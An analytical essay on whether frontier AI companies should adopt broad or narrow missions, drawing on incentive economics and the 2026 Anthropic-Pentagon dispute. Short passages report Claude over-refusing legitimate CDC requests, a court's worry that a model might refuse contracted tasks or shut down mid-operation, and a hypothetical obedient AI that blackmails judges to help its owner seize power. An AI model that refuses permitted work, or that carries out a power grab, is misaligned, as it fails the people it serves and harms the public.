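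A less sympathetic observer would say that a vague aim let OpenAI present ordinary commercial growth as public service. Altman writes that OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing while its revenue is relatively small, and pushes for data centres around the world, because it believes in "universal prosperity". That may be sincere, but a company that only wanted to dominate its market would do the same things. In *Our principles* he also reserves the right to change the principles as OpenAI learns more, a point The Decoder picked out in its critical account. The 2023 tax return lists free access to ChatGPT and its voice mode among the milestones that the charity achieved through its control of the business. Free access helps people, but it also attracts customers, and a mission to benefit humanity gives directors no way to separate the public benefit from the commercial one.

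Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, compares Altman's statements over the years. In 2017 Altman said that OpenAI never wanted to make decisions "to benefit shareholders". By 2019 he wanted "some of the benefits of capitalism", because he had failed to raise enough money for a nonprofit. Latsonas doubts that Altman simply changed his mind, and that a duty to all of humanity could restrain anybody. But OpenAI did need the money. Training frontier models costs billions of dollars, and even SSI took investors' money from early on. OpenAI's growth is therefore weak evidence that its vague mission was to blame.

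The pattern of OpenAI's edits is better evidence. Most of the promises it removed or left out, about openness, financial return and helping a rival, could have limited its growth. The Charter gives a safety reason for publishing less, so the loss of openness has an innocent explanation. It is harder to find such an explanation for leaving out the promise to help a rival, because OpenAI made that promise to prevent a dangerous race and now has more competitors than it did in 2018.

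At Anthropic the two accounts are harder to separate. The company announced its Fund just before a record share sale, and Rao (2026) noted in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* that the public was turning against AI at the time. Yet the founders' interest in giving long predates the company. Pollard retells co-founder Jared Kaplan's story of a car journey that he and Dario Amodei, then doctoral students, spent discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. Even if their concern is entirely sincere, the Fund's formula favours growth. Anthropic points out that the more it grows, the larger the share of the company it can dedicate to the public. A director who wanted to release a profitable but risky model could now cite the Fund's beneficiaries as a reason.

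Most of the causes the two companies have taken up so far have cost them money or shares but few sales, though OpenAI's restrictions on who may use GPT-Rosalind are a partial exception. A cause that obliged a company to sell less, or to release a model later, would be much stronger evidence of learning. Altman allows for this possibility when he says that OpenAI may at some point have to trade "some empowerment for more resilience", which would presumably mean giving its users less freedom to protect everyone else.

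## The case for a focused mission

A mission to benefit humanity doesn't give a director any guidance on how to weigh users' freedom against everyone else's protection. A single-task mission involves fewer such trade-offs. Three further arguments favour focus: people with one task work harder at it, outsiders can more easily tell whether they have succeeded, and the public is more likely to believe what they say. Most of the theory behind the first two comes from studies of government agencies, which often have several goals and no agreed way to weigh them.

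### Working for a reputation

In *The economics of career concerns, part II* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole found that officials who run government agencies have less incentive to put in effort when they pursue several missions. They built on a 1982 model by the economist Bengt Holmstrom, in which people work hard because good results make them look able and lead to better jobs later.

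The argument depends on four premises. Officials earn a fixed salary, so reputation is their main reason to make an effort. Employers can see an official's results, but not how much of each result came from ability, effort or luck. The same ability contributes to all of the official's tasks. Employers also know roughly how hard people in that position work, and allow for it. Hard work therefore doesn't make officials look more able than they are, but they keep working hard because doing less than employers expect would make them look less able.

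In a simplified version, an official's result on each task is the sum of their ability and their effort and luck on that task. Ability and luck are normally distributed, with variances s and e. If the official has n tasks, one more unit of effort on one task raises an employer's estimate of their ability by s/(ns + e). If s and e are both 1, the gain is 1/2 with one task, 1/3 with two and 1/5 with four.

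The gain shrinks because every result is evidence about the same ability, so an employer with four results relies less on each one. This would happen even if the official's attention were not divided. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) shows that incentives also weaken when an official has one task and employers see an extra sign of talent that effort cannot change. For example, an old exam mark as noisy as the result itself would cut the gain from 1/2 to 1/3, just as a second task does.

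Part I gives the one-task formula, s/(s + e), and a general condition that equates the marginal cost of effort on each task with the covariance between talent and the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the proportional change in the probability of the observed results when effort rises slightly. Applying the condition to n normally distributed results gives s/(ns + e), so the simplification agrees with the published theory. This formula doesn't determine the total amount of work done, which depends on the official's cost of effort. The table assumes that this cost is half the square of effort and that a unit of reputation is worth one unit of cost.

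| Number of tasks | Gain from one more unit of effort on a task | Total effort if all tasks draw on the same energy | Total effort if each task has its own separate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 4/5 |

So people with several missions don't always do less work in total, but anyone who cares mainly about one task, such as safety, still has reason to worry. Going from one task to four cuts effort on safety from 1/2 to 1/5 if work on one task doesn't make the others harder, and to 1/20 if the tasks draw on the same energy and the official divides it evenly.

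Incentives are weaker still under a fuzzy mission, one whose real priorities outsiders cannot tell from what the organisation says. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, explained this using students who can concentrate on Latin or on mathematics. In this version, results reveal ability only in a subject the student takes seriously. Suppose a student passes Latin and fails mathematics. The student probably concentrated on Latin, but a university can't be sure, so it gives less than full credit for the pass and less than full blame for the failure. Hard work then earns the student less credit, even if they spent all their time on one subject. Tirole claimed this only for the examples he and Dewatripont had worked out so far.

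The leaders of a company whose mission is to benefit humanity could be in the same position as the student. If their medical projects succeed and their safety work goes badly, they can say that medicine was the priority that year. Observers might half believe them, and the leaders would know this when deciding how much effort to put into safety.

Tirole also doubted that officials would divide their effort among tasks as a broad mission requires. If one clear success is enough to prove their ability, they do best to put all their effort into one task, and in some versions of the model a slight personal preference determines which one. An organisation with a broad mission could therefore end up focused on a single task that its board did not choose.

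The best objection to this argument is that stronger incentives help only when reputation depends on the right things. *Career Concerns, Monetary Incentives and Job Design* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2004) studies people with two tasks whose prospects depend on an outside job market, such as doctors who can treat more patients or spend longer with each. It finds that career incentives can be so strong that the burden of the extra effort outweighs what it produces. It is then better for two people to share responsibility for both tasks than to take one each, because sharing weakens the incentive. In other cases, weakening the incentive does harm, and separate jobs are better.

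An AI researcher's next employer may well be a rival that wants more capable models, so a narrow mission to build a safe and powerful system could make people work harder on making it powerful than on making it safe. The premise that one ability serves every task is also doubtful. If running a medical fund and finding faults in a model take unrelated abilities, success at one is no evidence of skill at the other, and the gain on each task stays at 1/2 however many tasks the company takes on.

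### Knowing what counts as failure

The argument from accountability starts with the political scientist James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989). Wilson observed that officials have weak financial incentives, several objectives and little autonomy, partly because their performance is hard to measure. He thought an agency should replace vague objectives with a few critical tasks, and should mostly resist new tasks that differ from its core work. The US Social Security Administration, for example, had the clear aim of paying benefits on time and accurately. A pensioner can tell whether the agency has failed to do this, but it is much harder to tell whether the State Department has failed at "promoting the long-range security and well-being of the United States", an example Tirole used in 1993.

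Michael Jensen, a financial economist, made the stronger claim that a company with several objectives has none. Managers can't maximise two things at once unless somebody has decided how much of one they should give up for the other. Without such a rule, they can defend almost any decision by naming whichever objective it served. This is awkward support for a safety mission, however, because Jensen wanted the single objective to be the firm's long-run market value. His argument would count against every public benefit corporation, even one whose only stated benefit was safety, since its directors would still have to balance safety against shareholders' returns.

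Tirole (2023), in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, applied similar reasoning to proposals that central banks should fight climate change and that competition authorities should pursue wider social goals. A central bank has no democratic mandate to make climate policy. It also lacks both the staff to check companies' claims about emissions and a method for deciding which investments are green. If the bank, the courts and several ministries all make climate policy, nobody can tell who is in charge of it. If competition authorities consider wider social goals, companies may exaggerate the social benefits of a merger or a cartel to get it approved.

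Tirole also warned of "mission substitution", in which an agency that takes on new missions without new resources may have to move staff away from its core work. He thought this especially likely if the new missions matter to politicians who can influence its leaders' careers. An AI company's executives don't answer to politicians in quite the same way, but they need goodwill from governments, investors and the public, who may notice a cure for a disease sooner than an improvement in safety testing.

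Tirole would much prefer governments to price carbon properly, but where they have failed to act, he accepts that a central bank could respectably step in as a "very last resort". He also accepts that agencies may have to exceed their powers in a crisis nobody foresaw, though he no longer counts climate change as one. In one of his examples, the European Commission prosecuted German carmakers for colluding to get around emissions rules. Car buyers had gained from the collusion, partly because the makers had agreed on the size of the tanks for exhaust-cleaning fluid, which left more room in the boot. Tirole thought the Commission reached the right outcome by the wrong process, because an authority that exists to protect consumers was doing the work of an environmental regulator.

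The exception could be large for AI, because many of its effects are new and governments have often not decided who should deal with them. A developer could reasonably claim to be the last resort for workers who lose their jobs to its products, for example. But by the same reasoning, it should give up that role once a government takes it on, and companies' broad missions don't usually include that limit.

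An organization with a broad mandate can also be held accountable if the weight given to each goal is published. The Dutch competition authority considered an agreement to close coal-fired power stations, which would have cost consumers €75 million a year. It valued the emissions the closure might have avoided at €30 million and ruled against the agreement. People can dispute the €30 million, but they can see how the authority reached its decision. In his 1993 paper, Tirole accepted that several goals with explicit weights would be as workable as profit, and that the difficulty lay in setting the weights and measuring the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give no such weights in their missions.

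Wilson himself saw a drawback to focus. In a passage that Tirole quotes, he says that agencies with a strong mission give only "perfunctory attention" to other tasks. Diplomats take little interest in the security of their embassies, for instance, and CIA officers don't worry enough about enemy spies. A laboratory whose staff care only about building one system might similarly neglect the security of its computers, and a thief who copied the system would have no reason to keep it safe.

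The case for a narrow mandate also depends on the task. In *Bureaucrats or politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2008) asked which decisions should go to elected politicians and which to unelected officials. Politicians do better when people's preferences are uncertain, when flexibility is valuable or when the losers from a policy need compensation. Officials do better when politicians would focus too much on the short term or when powerful interests have a lot at stake. AI has nearly all of these features, so the comparison supports both giving a developer a protected technical task and leaving the wider choices to elected politicians.

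### Being believed

People may distrust a company's reports even when it works hard and reports honestly. In his AI policy essay *Anthropic Against Itself*, Anton Leicht argues that Anthropic has this problem because it is trying to be a neutral authority on AI, an advocate of particular policies and a political outlier all at once.

Leicht's argument starts from the lack of information outside AI companies. Developers can see how people use their models, and the most capable models may exist only inside the companies that built them. If an AI system nearly caused a disaster, its developer might be the only organisation able to explain what happened. A company that sells AI also has some reason not to exaggerate the dangers, which should make its warnings more convincing. But opponents will discount evidence from an organisation that wants them to pass a law. Anthropic was the only major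 AI company that didn't reject SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, outright, and it later endorsed SB 53. It has also kept more distance from the Trump administration than its competitors have, and has since had an open dispute with the Pentagon. Leicht concludes that sceptics will discount Anthropic's findings whether or not it exaggerates.

The problem may also reinforce itself, because if people discount alarming findings, the company has an incentive to publish even more alarming ones. Some critics already saw an agenda in Anthropic's report on a spying campaign that used its programming tool, Claude Code. Leicht thinks they slightly missed the point, because anyone who sincerely believed that AI was dangerous would expect more information to help their case. He would still like Anthropic to do less politics, since other people can lobby but very few can provide authoritative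 information from inside a frontier developer.

Leicht gives much of the reply himself. He accepts that the roles are consistent, because someone who both expected great things from AI and feared it would probably act much as Anthropic does. He also accepts that Anthropic could give up neutrality instead, keep lobbying and work with more neutral organisations that could verify its research. This might suit a company that expects AI to transform the world within a few years, because a reputation for neutrality would take too long to build.

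It is also doubtful that his argument supports a narrow mission. Lobbying for safety laws fits within a mission to make AI safe, so a single-issue developer might do more of it than a broad one. Anthropic's discounts for charities, by contrast, give nobody a reason to doubt its warnings. Leicht is recommending that companies take on fewer public roles, which they could do under almost any mission. Keeping quiet isn't enough to make a company credible either, as SSI has published no research for anyone to assess.

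### A cure and too few monitors

Imagine a company whose mission is to ensure that AI benefits everyone. Its models sell well, and its $1 billion donation to medical research has produced a promising treatment for a serious disease. Its safety monitoring team, which searches records of the models' activity for signs of dangerous behaviour, needs 60 people and has 35. Could the board report a successful year?

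The board could report on the treatment and leave out the 25 empty posts, and every word of the report might be true. The treatment will help people, and helping people is the mission. A reader who saw nothing about the posts would have no particular reason to ask about them. The accountability argument is strong here because, if the company's only aim were safe AI, the treatment would be irrelevant and the board would have much less to fill its report with.

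The incentive argument also applies. The head of medical grants can point to a treatment, while the head of monitoring can point only to the absence of a disaster, which could also be luck, so an ambitious manager would probably prefer to run the grants. As for credibility, the gift might even make the public trust the company's safety assurances more than a team of 35 monitors can justify.

But the board of a single-issue company could also report success after cutting a team from 60 people to 35. The smaller team would probably catch fewer incidents, so the number recorded might fall, and the board could present that as progress. With a narrow mission, outsiders at least know what to ask about, but they may be unable to check the answer.

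Stopping the grants might not fill the empty posts either. The company may have plenty of money but too few qualified applicants. Or the grants may come from a separate foundation, as they do at OpenAI, so the company's managers can't redirect the money to salaries. The case for focus is much stronger when the two activities compete for something the company can't easily buy, such as its leaders' time.

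*Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016) studies this kind of competition in organisations generally. It finds that when attention is scarce, the best organisation closely coordinates a few tasks as events unfold and lets the rest follow a plan made in advance. The chosen tasks perform better and adapt more to changing conditions. The board in the example could do this without changing its mission, by fixing the medical budget once a year, leaving the grants to specialists and spending its meetings on monitoring.

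### Where the theory fits badly

The models of missions and careers describe public agencies, whose officials usually have fixed salaries and often have no direct rivals to be compared with. Frontier AI companies compete with one another and often pay staff partly in shares, so reputation is only one of several motives. Tirole wrote in 1993 that agencies and companies differed only in degree. In 2023 he had a "hunch" that companies might handle social aims better, because their managers have more at stake and their boards have more control, but he admitted that there was very little evidence either way. A company that asks its directors to weigh profit against the good of humanity also gives up some of its advantage over an agency, because profit alone is no longer a sufficient measure of whether they have done their job.

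A harder problem is that safety is difficult to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when some of a person's tasks are easy to measure and others aren't. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils in whatever the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, had even given pupils the answers. If two tasks compete for the same time and attention, rewarding one draws effort away from the other, and the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus.

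In *Lecture 5* of an MIT course on labour economics, Acemoglu (2024) gives a formula for the best bonus in a case like this. Suppose each extra hour of product work displaces half an hour of safety work, and an hour of safety work is worth twice as much to the company. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the best bonus for product work is zero. Acemoglu also lists incentives that went wrong. Soviet factories with targets based on the number of nails or the weight of material used turned out useless products. In Colombia, strong incentives led soldiers to murder civilians and dress them as guerrillas.

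A company with a narrow mission has the same difficulty, because building a safe superintelligence is one aim with at least two parts, and a system's capability is much easier to measure than its safety. In the career model, suppose that safety results are very noisy, so that luck has a variance of 9 while ability still has a variance of 1. An official who works only on safety then gains 1/10 from each unit of effort, while an official with four well-measured tasks gains 1/5 on each. Focusing on one badly measured task can therefore motivate an official less than working on several well-measured ones.

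Suppose the safety official also has to improve the system's capabilities, a task where luck has a variance of only 1. The same method of updating gives a gain of 9/19 for effort on capabilities and 1/19 for effort on safety. If both tasks draw on the same hours, an official who cared only about reputation would stop working on safety. These numbers are invented, and many people who work on safety care about it for its own sake. But a narrow mission removes medical grants and research on jobs and keeps capabilities work, which probably competes with safety more directly than either.

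Even so, parts of Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory favour focus. They found that an employer should restrict outside activities most severely when the main task is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission has a reason to keep selling, so the employer can allow them more personal business during working hours than an official on a fixed wage, who has no such reason. Safety monitoring is more like the official's job, which suggests that monitors shouldn't also have to help with product launches or charitable programmes.

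Holmstrom and Milgrom would also put the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job and the rest in another, with stronger rewards in the first. A broad company could follow this advice by not tying its safety staff's pay and promotion to the success of its products. A single-issue developer would need the same separation between the people who make its system more powerful and the people who decide whether it is safe.

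## The case for a broad public purpose

Keeping safety decisions away from the people who build a system may stop a dangerous release. It does nothing about harms that a system causes while working exactly as intended, and the main argument for a broad purpose starts from those harms. It has three premises:

1. Frontier AI causes harms and benefits that alignment does not cover.
2. The developer can affect many of them.
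3. A company that commits itself only to safety has no stated reason to act on them.

If all three premises are true, a developer that cares about its whole effect on the world should state a wider aim than safety. This conclusion also assumes that a private company is a suitable body to act on these things, and a critic can accept all three premises but reject that assumption.

### Harms and benefits that alignment leaves out

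*The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) sorts AI's risks by size. Small risks include bad health advice to one user, medium risks include propaganda, surveillance and job loss, and the largest are threats to humanity. These risks also differ in whether better alignment would reduce them. Bad health advice is usually a failure to do what the developer wanted, so better alignment should reduce it. But a system that accurately reads millions of private messages for a secret police force is doing what its user wants, and better alignment would make it more useful to the police.

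Job loss is similar. Suppose a firm replaces six of its ten bookkeepers with an AI system that makes no mistakes. A safety team would find nothing to report, even though six people had lost their jobs.

Harm to children, over which several US states have sued OpenAI, is harder to classify. A chatbot might talk to a lonely 13-year-old all night because she asked it to. It would be doing what she wanted, and perhaps what a developer that wanted people to use its product more had intended. Whether this is a failure of alignment depends on whether the developer should have aimed at what she wanted at the time or at what was good for her.

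The argument also covers benefits that people lose through too much caution. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a small example from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Staff at a disease agency have good reasons to ask questions that would look alarming from anyone else. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A company that cared only about avoiding harm would have had less reason to do so quickly.

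Suppose a new model would speed up a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a month, and the developer delays releasing the model by six months for further testing. The delay leads to 6,000 deaths. If it also cuts the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a billion people by one in 100,000, it saves 10,000 lives on average and is worthwhile. If it cuts the chance by only one in a million, it saves 1,000 lives on average, which is too few to justify the delay. A board whose only aim is safety would delay in both cases, because its mission gives it no reason to count the 6,000 deaths.

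### What the developer controls

Developers decide how to train a model, which safeguards to add, who may buy it and what the contract forbids. Anthropic, for example, stopped selling its services to companies under Chinese control, and says this cost it significant revenue in the short term.

A developer's control can shrink quickly after a sale. Anthropic supplied the US military with a special version of Claude, but it could not see what military users typed, change the model after delivery or shut it down. Its only protection against uses it objected to was a promise in the contract. Developers have even less control over jobs. They can study job losses, warn governments and pay for retraining, but employers decide whom to lay off. The second premise is therefore much stronger for surveillance and weapons than for unemployment.

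The third premise is only that a single-issue company has no stated reason to act. The company's directors may still worry about lawsuits, their reputation or their consciences. But a manager who wants to spend money on protecting children would have to justify it on grounds other than the mission, while colleagues could cite the mission for spending the money on something else.

### The obedient system

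Suppose a company sets out to build an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants, and succeeds. The system never misunderstands an order or pursues a goal of its own. Its owner then tells it to take over the country. The system breaks into the army's communications, blackmails judges and identifies everyone who might organise resistance, and within a month the owner rules alone.

If a company's mission is alignment, and alignment means matching a system's behaviour to its owner's intentions, the company could succeed completely and most people would still conclude that its mission had left something out.

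A defender of the single-issue mission could reply that its goal was never obedient AI. Sutskever has suggested building AI that cares about sentient life, and such a system would presumably refuse to help with a coup. But its developer would then have to decide which of a lawful owner's orders it should refuse. Alignment research might show how to build in those refusals, but it can't determine which ones are right.

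The defender could also define "safe" more broadly, so that it rules out seizures of power. The mission may then become a broad purpose, depending on how broad the definition is. A rule against helping anyone take power by force or fraud adds only one item to the mission, so the company could still decline all work on medicine, education and jobs, and outsiders would still know roughly what it was for.

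However, it is hard to keep the rule that narrow. An elected president might use the system to postpone an election, or a governing party might use lawful surveillance to watch its opponents. A company might come to control most of an economy by being better than its competitors. To decide which of these cases the rule covers, the developer needs a view about what makes power legitimate. And if it excludes coups because they are terrible for the people who live through them, it has some reason to exclude mass unemployment, which can also be terrible.

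A company that defines "safe" to cover every serious harm to society has taken on about half of a broad public purpose, though it still calls that purpose safety. Even this wide definition gives the company no reason to cure a disease or release a useful model sooner. A single-issue developer can reasonably extend "safety" no further than the rule against coups, but it should put that rule in writing. Otherwise it can widen the definition when that is convenient and narrow it when a customer objects.

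An owner may also find a system less reliable if it is built to refuse some orders. The US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) made a version of this complaint against Anthropic in 2026.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

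In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be very grave. It also argued that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

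Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage national security systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The German broadcaster DW reported that Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory", because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that Claude was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused to accept the clause on 26 February.

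The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

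#### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three "red lines" that bar the military from using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. According to CDO Magazine (2026), the terms also exclude intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency unless they sign a separate contract.

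Critics doubted that these protections were as strong as they sounded. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) pointed out that outsiders had no proof of it. Altman's summary also gives some grounds for doubt. One principle he listed was "human responsibility for the use of force", but a commander could be responsible for a weapon that chose its own targets. He also said the Pentagon already reflected the principles in "law and policy". If the agreement only repeats existing law, it would not stop the surveillance that worried Anthropic, which thought the law was out of date.

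OpenAI may have the stronger position in one respect, because it runs its models for the Pentagon through the cloud and keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. Anthropic had to rely on its customer to keep a promise. A technical safeguard could matter more than the wording of a contract, if OpenAI is willing to use it against a very important customer.

According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, OpenAI told the government that its rival Anthropic should not receive the supply chain label and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as recorded in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

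#### In the courts

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. They disagreed.

| Government action | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | A California judge blocked it on 27 August |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | The same judge blocked it |
| Designation under a 2010 defence procurement law | The same judge struck it down |
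| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law | An appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it publicly. The government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Their remaining argument was that the government could not trust Anthropic. Lin thought the government's behaviour was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, since it was still discussing sensitive work with Anthropic on the company's newer model, Mythos. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

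The Washington court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He was also concerned that an "overly constrained" model could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

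Katsas also used Anthropic's mission against it, in an opinion that Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had called its limits part of "the very purpose for which [the] company was founded", and had argued for such limits in public since it opened. The Pentagon knew this and still gave it a large contract. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon must have acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not to punish it for its opinions. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that the 2018 law did not authorise the designation at all.

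On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's words suggest it had other threats in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work.

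Anthropic says the designation that followed its refusal cost it billions of dollars in business. The refusal did not ruin the company, which held its record share sale later in the year.

### Which mission supports a refusal

Anthropic's reasons for refusing the two uses fit different kinds of mission. It objected to autonomous weapons mostly on the grounds that Claude would make mistakes. A company that cared only about safe AI could have made the same objection, though it would have to drop it once Claude became reliable enough.

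The case against mass surveillance was also partly technical, but that part is weak on its own because a more accurate Claude would make mass surveillance more effective, even though it would collect less by mistake. The main reason has to be political, and Amodei gave one when he said that AI can in some cases "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". A broad purpose includes that reason, as would a safety mission with a written rule about the abuse of power, but a mission limited to alignment doesn't.

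Anthropic's broad purpose made its refusal easier to justify but did not make it likely, because the same purpose could also have supported the opposite decision. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) begins with Amodei's belief in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. One of his directors could have argued from that belief that Anthropic should accept the clause and stay. OpenAI, whose mission is at least as broad as Anthropic's, signed.

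Company-law scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg explain the difference another way in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). They think Anthropic can't easily present a controversial contract as a way of raising money for good causes, because it exists primarily to develop AI safely, whereas OpenAI can, because some of its profits may go to a foundation that pays for medical research. If they are right, Anthropic's refusal owes more to the focused part of its mission than to the broad part, and OpenAI's philanthropy made it easier for the company to accept.

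Their explanation fits what happened, but they published it in April, after they knew the outcome, and compared only two companies. OpenAI also claimed to have kept the same limits, so it would deny that it had traded anything away. Personal relations may explain some of the difference. In a memo to staff, Amodei partly attributed the government's hostility to Anthropic's support for AI regulation and its failure to support Trump.

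### The missing mandate

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, and said that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. Rhetoric aside, this is a serious objection to broad missions. Voters can remove a government that fights badly or spies on them, but they can't remove Amodei, and nobody asked them whether his idea of democratic values should limit what their army does. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) complains that the California ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

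Declining to sell something, however, is much less than a veto. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The Pentagon's better evidence was Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting, in which he said Anthropic's leaders proposed that the military call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Requiring commanders to call a company during an operation would give it something close to a veto. A fixed limit that both sides agree on in advance is easier to defend.

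The objection would be stronger if every developer refused. OpenAI says several other frontier laboratories generally share its red lines. If they all enforced the same limits, a handful of executives would together decide what the world's most powerful army could do with AI. Many people who admired Anthropic's refusal might like this less if the executives had chosen different limits, such as refusing to help the tax authorities.

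Companies with narrow missions also make decisions for the public without being elected. Nobody elected the founders of SSI to decide when a superintelligence is safe enough for everyone else to live with. A company that agrees to help with mass surveillance changes how a democracy works, and nobody votes on that either. The lack of a public mandate is therefore a better argument for publishing limits and letting legislatures overrule them than for having no public purpose.

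### Governments have better instruments

A legislature can ban a kind of surveillance for every company at once, and it can tax AI profits to support people who lose their jobs. A developer can only bind itself, and the Pentagon had an agreement with OpenAI within a day of Anthropic's refusal. McDonnell and Rozenshtein had already written in 2024 that one laboratory's caution does no good if equally capable rivals carry on at full speed.

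They also explain why governments may fail to use their powers. Regulators often know less than the companies they regulate and may come to depend on them. Companies can move their research abroad. Worst of all, governments may want dangerous uses of AI themselves, especially in an arms race. The Pentagon dispute illustrates this last problem, because the executive branch wanted fewer limits on a technology whose use it would also have to police. Then a supplier's refusal might be one of the few checks available, even if it only delays the government and draws attention to what it wants.

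However, weak regulation is a poor excuse for a company that helps keep it weak. The excuse is also temporary, as Tirole argued about agencies that act as a last resort. McDonnell and Rozenshtein worry that unusual company structures could lull regulators into doing less than they should, and a reassuring mission statement could have the same effect. They suggested that governments might instead favour well-governed developers, for example when awarding contracts. About 17 months later, the Pentagon cut off one of the two companies they had discussed.

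### Ranking the priorities

The third objection is that "benefit" can justify almost anything, including both signing the Pentagon's contract and refusing it. Eldar and Ørberg likewise write that "beneficial AI" is not a precise standard.

A company could keep a broad purpose and rank what falls under it. Before OpenAI's restructuring, Dorff and Whitmer (2025) proposed part of this in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*. They wanted the new company's charter to put the mission above profit explicitly, because Delaware law otherwise lets directors of a public benefit corporation choose profit. They also wanted the charter to explain in more detail what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone, and they wanted someone independent to enforce it.

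A company that puts its mission above profit can still face conflicts within the mission, such as between defending a democracy and protecting its citizens from surveillance. It would need to rank the mission's goals to settle them. Its first priority might be to keep the risk of catastrophe below a published limit, followed by refusing to help anyone seize power or spy on a whole population, then preventing serious harm to its users, and finally spreading the benefits of AI as widely as it can.

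A company with this ranked list would have refused the Pentagon's clause, and the Pentagon could have predicted the refusal. Another company might rank national defence above the rule on surveillance and accept the clause. Outsiders could then compare the two lists and criticise either. The ranking also helps with the fuzzy missions in Tirole's theory. If everyone knows a company's first priority, the company can't excuse failing at it by claiming to have concentrated on another.

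A strict ranking of aims needs a published limit on risk. Without one, even the smallest reduction in the risk of catastrophe would count for more than any number of lives a new medicine could save, and the company might never release anything. With a limit, the company can turn to its other aims once the risk is low enough. It still has to judge how much danger the benefits are worth when it chooses the limit, but it does so in public, before it knows which product it will want to release.

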